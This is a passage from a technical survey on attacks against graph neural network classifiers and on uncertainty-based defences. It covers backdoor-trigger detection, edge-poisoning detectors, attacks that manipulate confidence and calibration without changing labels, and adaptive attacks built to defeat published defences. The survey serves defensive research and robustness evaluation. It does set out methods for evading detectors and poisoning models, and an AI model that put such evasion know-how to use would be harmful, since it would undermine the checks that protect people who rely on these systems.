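RIGBD reduced the success rate of all three attacks to below 0.5% on every graph in the table. With RGCN, which gives uncertain nodes less weight, the rate stayed above 90% on Cora. But an attack can fail even when the defense finds few of the poisoned nodes. With only two passes and 10% of edges dropped on OGB-arxiv, RIGBD found about 17% of the poisoned nodes, yet the attack succeeded in only 1.9% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues removed the triggers they had found but trained a normal network, the attack succeeded in about 80% of cases, so most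 of the protection in that test came from RIGBD's special training.

The method covers triggers in the training data, and detection at prediction time is left to future work. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) report in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* that a clean-label backdoor attack defeated several defences, including RIGBD. The attack leaves training labels unchanged and selects nodes by their uncertainty.

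### EDoG: scoring edges

A defender can also look for edges that don't fit the graph, without using predictive uncertainty. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combines three ways of doing this. A link predictor estimates how likely each existing edge is. A generative model learns to rebuild small subgraphs edge by edge, using training data from which the link predictor has removed the most suspicious half of the edges. An outlier detector examines the mix of classes around both ends of an edge.

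The generative model trains on each node's two-step neighbourhood. If the attacker has added only one edge, over 99% of these neighbourhoods don't contain it, so the model learns mostly from clean data. The outlier detector uses a GNN's predicted classes but not its confidence. One of the detector's features is the number of different classes among a node's neighbours, which is close to node diversity.

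EDoG needs the outlier detector because false edges can make each other look normal. If a paper has three neighbours in one class and gains one in another, the new edge stands out, but if it gains three, the new edges support each other. For direct attacks on Citeseer nodes with about five to ten links, the link predictor had an AUROC of 0.16, so it usually ranked false edges as more plausible than genuine ones. The outlier detector scored 0.80 on the same attacks. But for single false edges at Citeseer nodes with up to five links, the link predictor scored 0.86 and the outlier detector 0.09.

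The full pipeline averages the scores, and the outlier detector is included only when an edge's two nodes have more than six links in total. The table compares its AUROC with that of the Katz index, a simple score that counts the walks between two nodes and gives short ones more weight. The results cover Cora, Citeseer and a company's private graph of transaction rules.

| Attack | EDoG, three graphs | Katz, three graphs | EDoG, Cora and Citeseer | Katz, Cora and Citeseer |
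|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false edge | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Several edges at the target | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Several edges elsewhere | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Mettack, 5% of edges | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The EDoG abstract claims an AUROC above 0.8 against four attacks, but only two of the four averages reach that level, and including the private graph raises all four averages. For detecting a single false edge, EDoG is hardly better than counting walks.

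Low base rates are an even bigger problem for detecting attacked edges than attacked nodes. EDoG detected a single false edge at a Cora paper with up to five links with an AUROC of 0.95. At that AUROC, about 5% of the 5,429 genuine citations look more suspicious than the false one on average, so a person would have to check around 280 genuine citations before reaching it.

EDoG also tends to flag edges that are merely unusual. When Xu and colleagues added random edges to Cora and Citeseer, EDoG ranked them as more suspicious than genuine ones in nine of ten settings, though usually less strongly than the Katz index did. They think a detector should ignore such edges because no attacker chose them for their effect, but a defender worried about spam links might want them flagged.

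In one test, the attacker knew EDoG's scores and used only the quarter of possible edges that looked least suspicious. The success rate of single-edge attacks fell from 48% to 7% on Cora and from 46% to 22% on Citeseer. Avoiding suspicious edges therefore made the attacks much less successful, but these rates don't show how many of the remaining edges EDoG would find.

### Detection from network statistics

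*DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind RGCN) detects attacked nodes without using the classifier's output. It trains a random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, on 17 statistics of each node's position and two-step neighbourhood, such as its number of links and how many of its neighbours are linked to each other.

Detection can work because attacks tend to produce certain structures. Zhu and colleagues derive from Nettack's objective that it should tend to add false neighbours with few links, because these carry more weight in a GCN. It should also create common neighbours between the target and other nodes. A single statistic was enough to detect Nettack with over 75% accuracy, Mettack with about 90%, and GradArgmax, a gradient-based attack on single nodes, with up to 98%.

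These accuracies depend on the mix of attacked and clean nodes in the test. If 1% of nodes are attacked, a detector that never flags a node is 99% accurate. The forest also learns from examples of known attacks, so it is unclear how well it would detect an attack that follows different patterns. DETECTA and EDoG don't need such examples.

### Which detectors have met the same attacks

The clearest comparison is between DETECTA, DTA, Prox and the detectors that don't use predictions, which were all tested against the same five attacks on the same graphs. EDoG was also tested against Nettack and Mettack on Cora and Citeseer, but it ranks edges and DETECTA ranks nodes, so their scores aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues compared RIGBD with other defences against the same backdoor attacks on attack success rate and accuracy on clean nodes, but they report recall and precision only for RIGBD.

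The comparisons for DETECTA, EDoG and RIGBD also leave out the simplest candidates, a node's confidence and entropy. In the worked example, disagreement revealed an attack that left confidence unchanged, but these experiments don't show how often that happens on real graphs.

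## Can an attacker manipulate the uncertainty estimate itself?

The attacks discussed so far are designed to change labels, and any change in uncertainty is a side effect. An attacker can also target the uncertainty directly without changing any predicted label, so a defender who monitors only accuracy notices nothing. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers from 2020 onwards and on GNNs in 2026. Lowering a GNN's confidence in a node is easy. How much harm an attacker can do by raising it is less clear, partly because the usual measure of calibration doesn't show that kind of harm well.

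### Attacks on the confidence of image classifiers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that makes image classifiers less confident when they are right and more confident when they are wrong. For each image, the attack finds the small change in the pixels that most increases the network's confidence. It makes this change if the prediction is wrong and the opposite change if the prediction is right. If a change would alter the predicted label, the attack tries a smaller one.

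The attack worked on plain confidence, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a network trained to abstain. At the strongest setting, about 20% of one classifier's most confident predictions were wrong, although its overall accuracy hadn't changed. The changes to the images can be smaller than in an ordinary attack because no image has to cross the decision boundary. But the attacker needs the true labels to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence of each prediction.

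*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares attacks that lower all confidences, attacks that raise them all, and attacks that lower confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones. The table shows what ideal versions of these attacks would do to a network with seven classes and an accuracy of 0.8. For accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, the ECE values are $q - 1/K$, $1 - q$ and $1 - q/K$ respectively. Obadinma and colleagues prove that the last value is an upper bound.

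| Ideal attack | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower all | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Raise all | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Lower if right, raise if wrong | 0.14 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

For an accurate network, lowering all confidences increases the ECE much more than raising them does, because most predictions are correct and should have high confidence. Real attacks are less extreme, so they may preserve more of the ranking.

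### Attacks on Dirichlet models

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested four Dirichlet models on images and tabular data. One of them, PostNet, estimates evidence with a normalizing flow, as the Graph Posterior Network does. They first ran ordinary attacks, which try to change the predicted label, and checked whether the models were more uncertain about attacked inputs than about clean ones.

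On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, PostNet's area under the precision-recall curve was 67% for small changes to the images, 42% for larger ones and 31% for the largest. If there were as many attacked images as clean ones, random guessing would score about 50%, and a completely reversed ranking would score 31%. The strongest attack therefore seems to have made almost every attacked image look more certain than the clean ones. The pattern matches the voting example, where the entropy rises until the label flips and then falls. On one tabular dataset, however, PostNet scored 99% for the largest changes.

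Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty estimates themselves. Without an attack, PostNet scored 82% at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which it hadn't seen in training. Its score fell to 22% when they made the photographs look unfamiliar to the model, and to 23% when they made the house numbers look familiar. The other three models also lost most of their ability to make this distinction.

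They also found that PostNet's score for telling right predictions from wrong ones fell from 99% to 8% under a moderate attack on the labels, but part of that drop just reflects lower accuracy. Most predictions are wrong after the attack, so a score that low is possible only if it measures how well the ranking finds the right predictions. On that measure, a random ranking would score about the same as the network's accuracy, so its score would also fall as accuracy fell.

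None of these experiments used a graph. They suggest that an attacker who can change node features could manipulate GPN's feature evidence, but they don't show how that evidence would respond to the word changes possible on a citation graph.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Kopetzki and colleagues found that it made their models' uncertainty more robust on either familiar or unfamiliar images, but not both. Obadinma and colleagues also trained networks on their own calibration attacks, and found significant limitations in all the defences they tried.

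Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic. They consider a problem with two classes, where the true probability of one class is $z$ and an attacker can shift the network's probability by $\beta$. The best prediction under adversarial training is then

$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z - 1).$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network should predict 0.74, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training thus makes a network underconfident, so an attacker has to move the network's prediction further to make it overconfident.

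Tests on 23 adversarially trained image classifiers were mostly consistent with this. Of the 15 models for CIFAR-10, 14 were underconfident before any attack, and only five were overconfident after an attack that raised their confidence. However, this kind of robustness doesn't mean the probabilities are accurate. One of the most stable models was underconfident by 39 percentage points on clean images, and the attack that raised its confidence improved its calibration by reducing this gap to 29 points.

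The models also became worse at detecting images from unfamiliar classes when an attacker raised the models' confidence in those images. In the worst case, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.35. Ledda and colleagues measured uncertainty only by entropy, so their results don't show whether adversarial training protects estimates of model uncertainty.

### Changing a node's confidence but not its label

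*The Confidence Trap* applies calibration attacks to a GCN. The attacker acts after the defender has trained and calibrated the network, and can only add or remove edges at the target node. In this white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's gradients and sees its confidence. The paper's running-time analysis limits the attacker to five changes per target, while another experiment varies the limit from half to twice the average number of edges per node.

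The attack raises confidence by minimising $1 - p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of the predicted class. Lowering confidence is harder. The objective used for images minimises the gap between the two most probable classes, but a small gap doesn't guarantee low confidence when there are many classes. If a GCN with seven classes gives two of them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, the gap is only 0.01, but the confidence is 0.50, far above the minimum of 0.14. The next edge added may also flip the label, and an attacker can't add part of an edge, whereas a pixel can be changed by as little as needed.

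The new attack, UGCA, instead minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and a uniform distribution over the $C$ classes:

$$\sum_{c} p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{1/C} = \ln C - H(p).$$

Since $\ln C$ is constant, this is the same as maximising the entropy. The attack then tries to avoid edges that would flip the label. For each candidate edge, it uses the gradient to estimate the gap between the top two classes after the change, and multiplies the edge's estimated benefit by this gap.

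For example, suppose the gap is 0.2. One edge has a benefit of 0.5 but would reduce the gap to −0.1, so its score is −0.05. Another has a benefit of 0.3 but would leave a gap of 0.1, so its score is 0.03 and the attack chooses this edge. If the label flips anyway, the attack switches to an objective that restores it. The attack also keeps several candidate graphs at each step, because the edge that looks best now may leave no good choices later.

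The table shows the results for 100 target nodes. FGA is the gradient attack from the earlier tests of UM-GNN, but here it uses the objective for images.

| Attack | Targets attacked successfully | Average change in confidence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge changes at the target | 100 | −0.24 | 2.1 s |
| FGA | 76 | −0.29 | 4.9 s |
| UGCA | 100 | −0.36 | 9.5 s |

Random changes achieved about two thirds of UGCA's reduction, so an attacker doesn't need to know much about the network to lower its confidence. UGCA's main advantage over FGA may be that it fails less often. If FGA's average counts its 24 failures as zero, its reduction on the other 76 nodes averaged about 0.38, slightly larger than UGCA's.

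A drop of this size matters when a network answers only if its confidence is high enough. A prediction with confidence 0.95 would fall to 0.59 under UGCA and to 0.71 under random changes, so a network that requires at least 0.75 would decline to answer in both cases. *The Confidence Trap* gives the example of a fraudster whose fraud score drops from 99% to 60%. The account still looks fraudulent, but the score is too low for an automatic block, so a person has to review it.

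### Calibrated networks under attack

*The Confidence Trap* also tested whether calibration methods keep a GCN's confidence accurate under these attacks. The table gives the ECE after the FGA-based attack, then after UGCA, with both set to lower confidence. CaGCN, like GATS, uses each node's neighbours to adjust its confidence. DCGC reweights the edges to emphasise the informative ones.

| Calibration method | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
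|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 4.8% / 8.9% | 4.1% / 6.9% | 6.5% / 10.0% | 7.4% / 13.5% |
| GATS | 5.4% / 12.5% | 4.7% / 11.2% | 5.6% / 11.6% | 6.5% / 15.1% |
| CaGCN | 5.2% / 10.8% | 4.1% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 11.3% | 5.2% / 15.2% |
| DCGC | 2.8% / 2.8% | 2.8% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 5.8% | 6.2% / 6.5% |

With temperature scaling on Pubmed, the ECE was 5.5% on the clean graph. The FGA-based attack raised it by about two percentage points and UGCA by eight. UGCA also harmed the calibration of GATS and CaGCN much more than FGA did. DCGC's ECE hardly changed.

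The paper concludes that graph-aware calibration is the key to trustworthy GNNs under attack, but the table supports this only for DCGC. GATS and CaGCN also use the graph, yet after UGCA both were less well calibrated than temperature scaling on all four graphs. We would expect this if false edges distort the correction as well as the prediction. Temperature scaling applies the same fixed number to every node, so an attacker at prediction time can't change that number.

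Calculating an ECE requires many predictions, so these values presumably combine separate attacks on many nodes. An attacker who targets only a few nodes would hardly affect the ECE of the whole graph, even if the model's confidence on those nodes dropped sharply. The ECE after UGCA was much lower on two larger graphs. It was between 1.1% and 2.7% on OGB-arxiv, depending on the calibration method, and at most 1.2% on Reddit, a graph of forum posts.

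### Was the attack adapted to each calibration method?

DCGC may be stable because its edge weights suppress the false edges, or because the attack selected the wrong edges. If UGCA computed its gradients on the original GCN, it would select edges that matter to that network, but DCGC might give those edges little weight. An attack that computed gradients through DCGC's weights could then find more harmful edges.

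*The Confidence Trap* doesn't report whether the gradients pass through each calibration method. The white-box setting would allow this, but the "model gradient" the attacker knows could be the GCN's alone. The difference matters less for temperature scaling, because edges that make a node's scores more similar will lower its confidence both before and after scaling.

As the attacker changed more edges, the ECE rose most with temperature scaling, while with DCGC it rose at first and then levelled off. The plateau is encouraging, but it could also occur if UGCA were using the wrong gradients. Comparing UGCA with random edge changes on a network calibrated with DCGC would help test this. If UGCA did no more damage than random changes, its gradients would probably be wrong.

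### Attacks that raise the confidence

The attack in *The Confidence Trap*, which aims to make GNNs overconfident, raised the ECE in 13 of 20 cases across five calibration methods and four graphs. The ECE fell in six cases and stayed the same in one. The average rose only from 3.9% to 4.9%, and with DCGC the ECE didn't rise on any graph. The paper describes the attack as consistently effective, but the reported values are less clear.

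Some of these differences may be noise. Cora's test set has only about 340 nodes, and the results have no error bars. On Cora, DCGC's ECE was 4.7% without an attack, 4.1% after the attack that raised confidence, and 2.8% after the attack that lowered it. It seems unlikely that both attacks really improved calibration.

However, a small change in ECE doesn't mean that the attack did little harm. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 nodes correctly, each with confidence 0.95, and the other ten incorrectly, each with confidence 0.6. Its ECE is

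$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.105.$$

If an attacker raises every confidence to 0.99, all the nodes fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.9, and the ECE is 0.09, a slight improvement in calibration. But the AUROC for finding errors drops from 1 to 0.5. Before the attack, the defender could have rejected all ten errors with a confidence threshold of 0.75. With the same threshold, the defender now accepts them all.

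This could well happen on a real graph, because GNNs tend to be underconfident on clean graphs, and raising the confidence of correct predictions brings it closer to their accuracy. In a preliminary test, even the simple FGA-based version of the attack raised the confidence to nearly 1. The reported ECE values don't show the confidence of the misclassified nodes before and after the attack, which is needed to judge the harm.

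### A check of the theorem on accuracy and vulnerability

*The Confidence Trap* also includes a theorem (Theorem 4.1) about ideal attacks on a network with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}$ and $K$ classes. For the ideal attack that raises confidence, it gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{(K-2)\,\mathrm{acc} + 1}{K},$$

which grows with accuracy. The paper infers that more accurate networks are more vulnerable. This formula doesn't follow from the paper's own definition of the error. The following derivation is a separate check and isn't part of the paper.

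The proof uses a *class-wise* ECE. For each class $k$, all nodes are sorted into bins by their predicted probability for that class. Each bin's gap is the difference between its average predicted probability and the share of its nodes whose true class is $k$. The class-wise ECE averages these gaps within each class, weighted by bin size, and then averages the results over the classes.

After the ideal attack, each node has probability 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the others. For class $k$, this leaves only two bins:

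- The bin with probability 1 contains the nodes that the network assigns to class $k$. The ones that contribute to the error are those that really belong to another class. Let $a_k$ be their number.
- The bin with probability 0 contains all other nodes. The ones that contribute are those that really belong to class $k$. Let $b_k$ be their number.

With $n$ nodes in total, class $k$ contributes $(a_k + b_k)/n$. Every misclassified node appears once in some $a_k$, for the class it was wrongly given, and once in some $b_k$, for its true class. The sum over all classes is therefore twice the error rate, and

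$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{a_k + b_k}{n} = \frac{2\,(1-\mathrm{acc})}{K}.$$

This value *falls* as accuracy rises. With $K = 7$ and an accuracy of 0.8, it is 0.057, while the theorem gives 0.714. The error in the published proof is in the bin with probability 0, where it counts all correctly classified nodes instead of the nodes whose true class is $k$. For example, a theory paper that the network classifies correctly should have probability 0 for every other class, but the proof counts that 0 as an error for each of them.

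A classifier whose predictions are all correct with confidence 1 has no calibration error. The corrected formula gives 0 in this case, but the theorem gives $(K-1)/K$, or 0.857 for seven classes. The ordinary ECE after this attack is $1 - \mathrm{acc}$, which also falls as accuracy rises.

For the ideal attack that lowers confidence, the theorem gives a calibration error of $\mathrm{acc} - 1/K$. This is correct for the ordinary ECE, as in the table of ideal attacks above, but not for the class-wise version, which would be zero if all classes were the same size. Attacks that lower confidence can therefore harm calibration more in more accurate networks, but attacks that raise confidence cannot.

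The paper also concludes that networks with more classes are more vulnerable. For attacks that raise confidence, the corrected formula decreases as the number of classes grows. For attacks that lower confidence, the worst case grows with the number of classes, but the experiments show no such trend. Pubmed, with three classes, has an ECE between 12% and 16% after UGCA with every method except DCGC, while OGB-arxiv, with 40 classes, has an ECE below 3%. The attack changes only a few edges, so it stays far from the worst case. The mistake in the proof doesn't affect these measurements.

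### Using vulnerability estimates to choose targets

Attackers can also use uncertainty to decide where to concentrate their limited changes to the graph. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) does this with *randomized smoothing*, a technique that defenders use to prove that a prediction is robust. The method makes many noisy copies of the graph by adding or removing the link between each pair of nodes with a small probability, then predicts every node's class on every copy. If the network nearly always classifies a node correctly, the majority prediction for that node provably won't change unless an attacker adds or removes more than $S$ edges, where $S$ is the node's certified size.

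Wang and colleagues flip each node pair with a probability of only 0.001, but Cora has about 3.7 million pairs, so a noisy copy contains around 3,700 changes, nearly all of them false edges. A node's certified size depends on how stable its prediction is under these random changes. A defender could also use that stability as an uncertainty estimate.

The attack multiplies each node's loss by the weight

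$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{S}},$$

which is 0.5 for $S = 0$, 0.12 for $S = 2$ and 0.007 for $S = 5$. The weights direct most of the budget to fragile nodes, and any attack based on a sum of node losses can use them. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora after attacks that changed 20% of the edges. (The paper defines these values as the share of misclassified nodes, but they only make sense as the remaining accuracy, because stronger attacks have lower values.)

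| Attack | No weights | Weights from number of links | Weights from certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, evasion | 71% | 70% | 66% |
| Min-max, poisoning | 62% | 61% | 55% |
| Mettack variant, poisoning | 68% | 66% | 62% |

Weighting by certified size lowered the accuracy by another five to seven percentage points. Weighting by the number of links, which is much easier to compute, lowered it by only one or two points, and random weights made the attacks weaker. The gain therefore comes from the vulnerability estimate rather than from uneven weights alone. The estimate takes more computation for a poisoning attack, because the attacker has to train a new network on each noisy copy. Wang and colleagues used 20 copies for poisoning and 200 for evasion.

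These fragile nodes, like the easily flipped nodes in MiBTack's tests, probably had low confidence before the attack, so a defender who abstains on uncertain nodes might lose less accuracy than these figures suggest.

Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a defence on Cora. It raised accuracy under one version of their attack from 73% to 76%, but lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 84% to 73%. For a graph that may never be attacked, an 11-point loss is large compared with a three-point gain.

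### What would this do to a defence that weights by uncertainty?

If a network uses uncertainty to weight messages, an attacker who manipulates one node's uncertainty can change the label the network predicts for another. In the earlier example for UAG, a paper with three true neighbours and one false one got the right label only because the false neighbour looked uncertain and so had a weight of just 0.10. If the attacker makes the false neighbour look as certain as the others, its weight rises to 0.56 and the paper gets the wrong label.

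It should be easier for an attacker to make true neighbours look uncertain than to make other nodes look certain. UAG uses the smaller of the weights from model uncertainty and data uncertainty, so an attacker has to lower both uncertainties to increase a node's influence but only has to raise one to reduce it. Underconfidence attacks on GCNs also show that an attacker can raise uncertainty by changing few edges and with little knowledge.

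Suppose a paper and three neighbours from its own class each score 2 in favour of the true class. The paper also has a genuine citation to another subject, which scores −5. If all five nodes look certain, the sum is 8 − 5 = 3 before weighting, and the prediction is right. The attacker then changes edges at the three neighbours from the paper's own class, which keep their labels but now look uncertain. With UAG's weights, the sum becomes

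$$0.56 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 6 - 0.56 \times 5 = -1.08,$$

and the prediction is wrong. The attacker hasn't touched the paper or any of its links. If the neighbours' messages stay the same, an ordinary GCN still classifies the paper correctly, so in this example the defence itself creates the vulnerability. (In a real network, the changed edges would also alter those messages somewhat.)

A milder weighting gives the attacker less influence. In this example, the prediction stays correct as long as the three neighbours keep more than half of their weight relative to the other messages. HU-GNN guarantees only that they keep 37%, so even its mild penalty could flip the label.

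Node diversity may be especially easy to manipulate. If a paper has 100 neighbours, a single false link from it to a labelled paper of a new class puts that label within two steps of all 100. UAG weights nodes by a network's estimate of uncertainty, not by the number of different labels nearby, so the effect might be smaller, but one false link could still reduce the weight of many nodes.

These examples are predictions from the formulas, not experimental results. *The Confidence Trap* tests calibration methods but not defences that weight messages by uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested UAG only against random edges and attacks on labels. A direct test would run UGCA on the neighbours of a node in a network defended by UAG, then check whether the node's own label changes.

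## Do uncertainty-based defences hold against attacks designed for them?

RGCN, a defence that uses uncertainty, has been tested against attacks designed for it, and it gave little or no more protection than a well-tuned GCN. A limited search found no such tests of UAG, UM-GNN or their successors. The published results for those defences come from attacks not designed for them, which can make a weak defence look strong.

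### Why a fixed attack flatters a defence

In a typical test, researchers attack an undefended GCN, then run the defended network on the altered graph. This shows whether the defence works against the edges that harm a GCN most, but other edges may do more harm to the defended network.

Suppose a paper and its three true neighbours each score 2 in favour of the true class. An attacker can link the paper to one of two papers from another class. Of all these papers, only false neighbour X, one of the attacker's two options, looks uncertain. The table compares a plain sum of the scores with a sum weighted by UAG's values from the earlier example, 0.56 for certain nodes and 0.10 for uncertain ones.

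| False neighbour | Its score | Its weight in the defence | Sum without the defence | Sum with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −10 | 0.10 | −2 (wrong) | 3.48 (right) |
| Y | −9 | 0.56 | −1 (wrong) | −0.56 (wrong) |

An attack on the undefended network picks X because X lowers the sum further, but the defence then gives the right answer. An adaptive attack instead picks Y, which defeats the defence.

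In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, testing the defence GRAND only with Nettack would have suggested that it protects the network well. GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the node features. With two changes per target on Cora, Nettack caused an undefended GCN to misclassify 50% of the targets, compared with 30% for GRAND. A naive attack, which only links the target to a well-connected node or cuts one of its links, caused the GCN to misclassify 23% of the targets and GRAND 63%.

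A defence can also exploit a pattern in one attack. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) observes that Mettack spreads its changes unevenly over the graph. The paper's defence, Flip-GCN, trains the GCN on the validation nodes instead of the training nodes, which greatly increased accuracy on graphs poisoned by Mettack. But an attacker who knew about the swap could presumably run Mettack with the validation nodes as the training set.

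### How the adaptive attacks worked

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022). Almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, the team chose seven defences, usually the most cited in each category. Their attacker knows the network, its weights, the data and every defensive measure, and can change edges but not features.

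| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes with few features in common | Considers only edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a simplified (low-rank) version | Favours edges that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph together with the network | Uses several trained copies of the defence |
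| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features | Keeps the randomness fixed during a poisoning attack |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | Lets gradients reach edges that the filter removes |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to features with high variance | Follows the ordinary gradient |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median | Lets gradients reach edges that don't exist yet |

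A gradient attack relies on estimates of how much each possible edge would change the result, but a filter or an unstable calculation can hide this effect. In most of these adaptations, the attacker therefore replaces or switches off that component while searching for edges, then tests the altered graph on the complete defence.

SVD-GCN shows how this works. If $A$ is the original graph and $\delta A$ the attacker's changes, the defence computes a low-rank approximation $\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A)$, whose gradients are very unstable. The attack replaces it with

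$$\mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $W$ estimates how much of each changed edge would survive the approximation. A first version of this attack took about three days of work, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues used Cora-ML and Citeseer with five random splits into training, validation and test nodes. They tested all seven defences against evasion and poisoning, using global and local attacks. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks had 120 targets per split and could make up to twice as many changes as the target had edges. For every budget, they kept the result of the most damaging attack.

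They also tuned the settings of both the defences and the GCN for robustness, which considerably improved most of them. Comparing a defence with an untuned GCN can therefore overstate the defence's benefit, because ordinary settings could bring some of the same gains. For RGCN, they removed dropout and used 20 times as much weight decay, but left $\gamma$, which controls how strongly variance reduces a message, at 1.

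### What the attacks did to the seven defences

For global attacks, the study summarises robustness in one number, based on the accuracy $c(b)$ that remains after an attack with budget $b$. It measures the area between this curve and the accuracy $a$ of a network that ignores the edges:

$$\int_0^{b_0}\bigl(c(b) - a\bigr)\,db.$$

The limit $b_0$ is the attack budget at which the two accuracies are equal. At larger budgets, the defender would do better to discard the graph. After rescaling, a score of 0% means the defence is no better than the feature-only network, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For local attacks, the score is the area under the curve.

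Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks made for a GCN. This is a relative drop, for example from 0.50 to 0.30. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

SVD-GCN did worst. On Cora-ML, its accuracy fell to 24% and 9% in the two global settings, with no more than 5% of edges changed. Almost half of the defences were less robust than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage, and only in some settings. GRAND, for instance, did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

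The defences may compare less well with the GCN than the study's results suggest. An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. Many researchers have worked on attacking GCNs, while each adaptive attack in the study was a first attempt. The study therefore probably overestimates the robustness of the defences more than that of the GCN.

### Where RGCN's variances fall short

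RGCN isn't one of the two exceptions, so its variances made it little or no more robust than a tuned GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues plot its results but don't list the accuracies.

RGCN was also one of the easier defences to attack. All of its steps allow gradients to pass, so an ordinary gradient attack was enough. The only adjustment was for poisoning attacks that backpropagate through training. RGCN draws its final scores from

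$$\mu + r\sqrt{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $s$ the variance, $r$ a random number and $\epsilon$ a small constant. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $r/(2\sqrt{s+\epsilon})$. At $s = 0$, this is $5{,}000\,r$ with the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, which can make the calculation unstable. The attack uses $\epsilon = 10^{-2}$ instead, which reduces the derivative to $5r$.

The study didn't test RGCN's components separately, so it doesn't establish which part of the variance mechanism failed. One possible explanation, based on the formulas, is that an attacker who knows the weights can calculate every node's first-layer variances in advance, because adding a false edge at prediction time doesn't change them.

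In the earlier example for RGCN, the defence corrected the prediction only if the false neighbour's variance was above about 0.32. An adaptive attacker would choose a neighbour whose variance is below that value. The code also sets negative variances to zero, which gives an attention weight of $e^0 = 1$, so the message passes at full strength. If this explanation is right, the weakness is that the variance depends on the false neighbour alone, not on whether it fits the target.

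Graphs altered to defeat RGCN also harmed other models. For poisoning, combining attacks on RGCN and ProGNN was nearly as effective as the strongest pair in every case. This suggests that the attack on RGCN mostly exploits weaknesses that other GNNs share.

### RGCN in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues provide exact numbers for RGCN, though from attacks that weren't designed for it. Their benchmark includes over 453,000 experiments, about 354,500 of which were used to choose model settings. For each of five data splits, they picked the settings with the best validation results on the clean graph. They trained the model three times with those settings and attacked 50 nodes that it classified correctly, making one to five changes per node. The attacker plans these changes on an undefended substitute model.

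The table gives the share of targets misclassified after a single change, averaged over the seven attacks in the benchmark, including the naive one. (The averages for the GCN are calculated from the published results for each attack.)

| Attack and graph | GCN | RGCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, Cora | 26.7% | 26.8% | 7.4% |
| Evasion, Citeseer | 25.4% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| Evasion, Pubmed | 30.6% | 31.4% | 3.8% |
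| Poisoning, Cora | 29.4% | 30.2% | 8.2% |
| Poisoning, Citeseer | 29.9% | 27.2% | 4.5% |
| Poisoning, Pubmed | 30.3% | 31.2% | 5.1% |

RGCN was slightly better than the GCN on Citeseer and slightly worse on the other two graphs. Larger attack budgets didn't give it a clear advantage. With five changes on Cora, the evasion version of FGA made the GCN misclassify 64.7% of the targets and RGCN 63.2%, and the gap was never more than 1.6 points at smaller budgets. Ngo and colleagues call RGCN the least robust of the defences on the citation graphs, where it misclassified an average of 56% of targets after five changes.

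These results are harder to explain than those of the adaptive attacks, because RGCN clearly outperformed a GCN in its original tests. Part of the difference may be due to the GCN's carefully chosen settings. The benchmark also sets $\gamma$ to 0.5, while the original experiments used 1. A message with a variance of 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.37, so the benchmark tested a milder version of the defence. But Mujkanovic and colleagues kept $\gamma$ at 1 and still found little or no benefit.

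### How much the choice of targets matters

Including the nodes with the most and fewest links among the targets lowered the attacks' success rates by almost 10 percentage points on average, compared with selecting targets regardless of their number of links. For PR-BCD with three changes on Pubmed, the difference was 26 points. In evasion tests on Cora, the three strongest attacks caused undefended models to misclassify 88% of targets with one link, 61% with five and 31% with ten.

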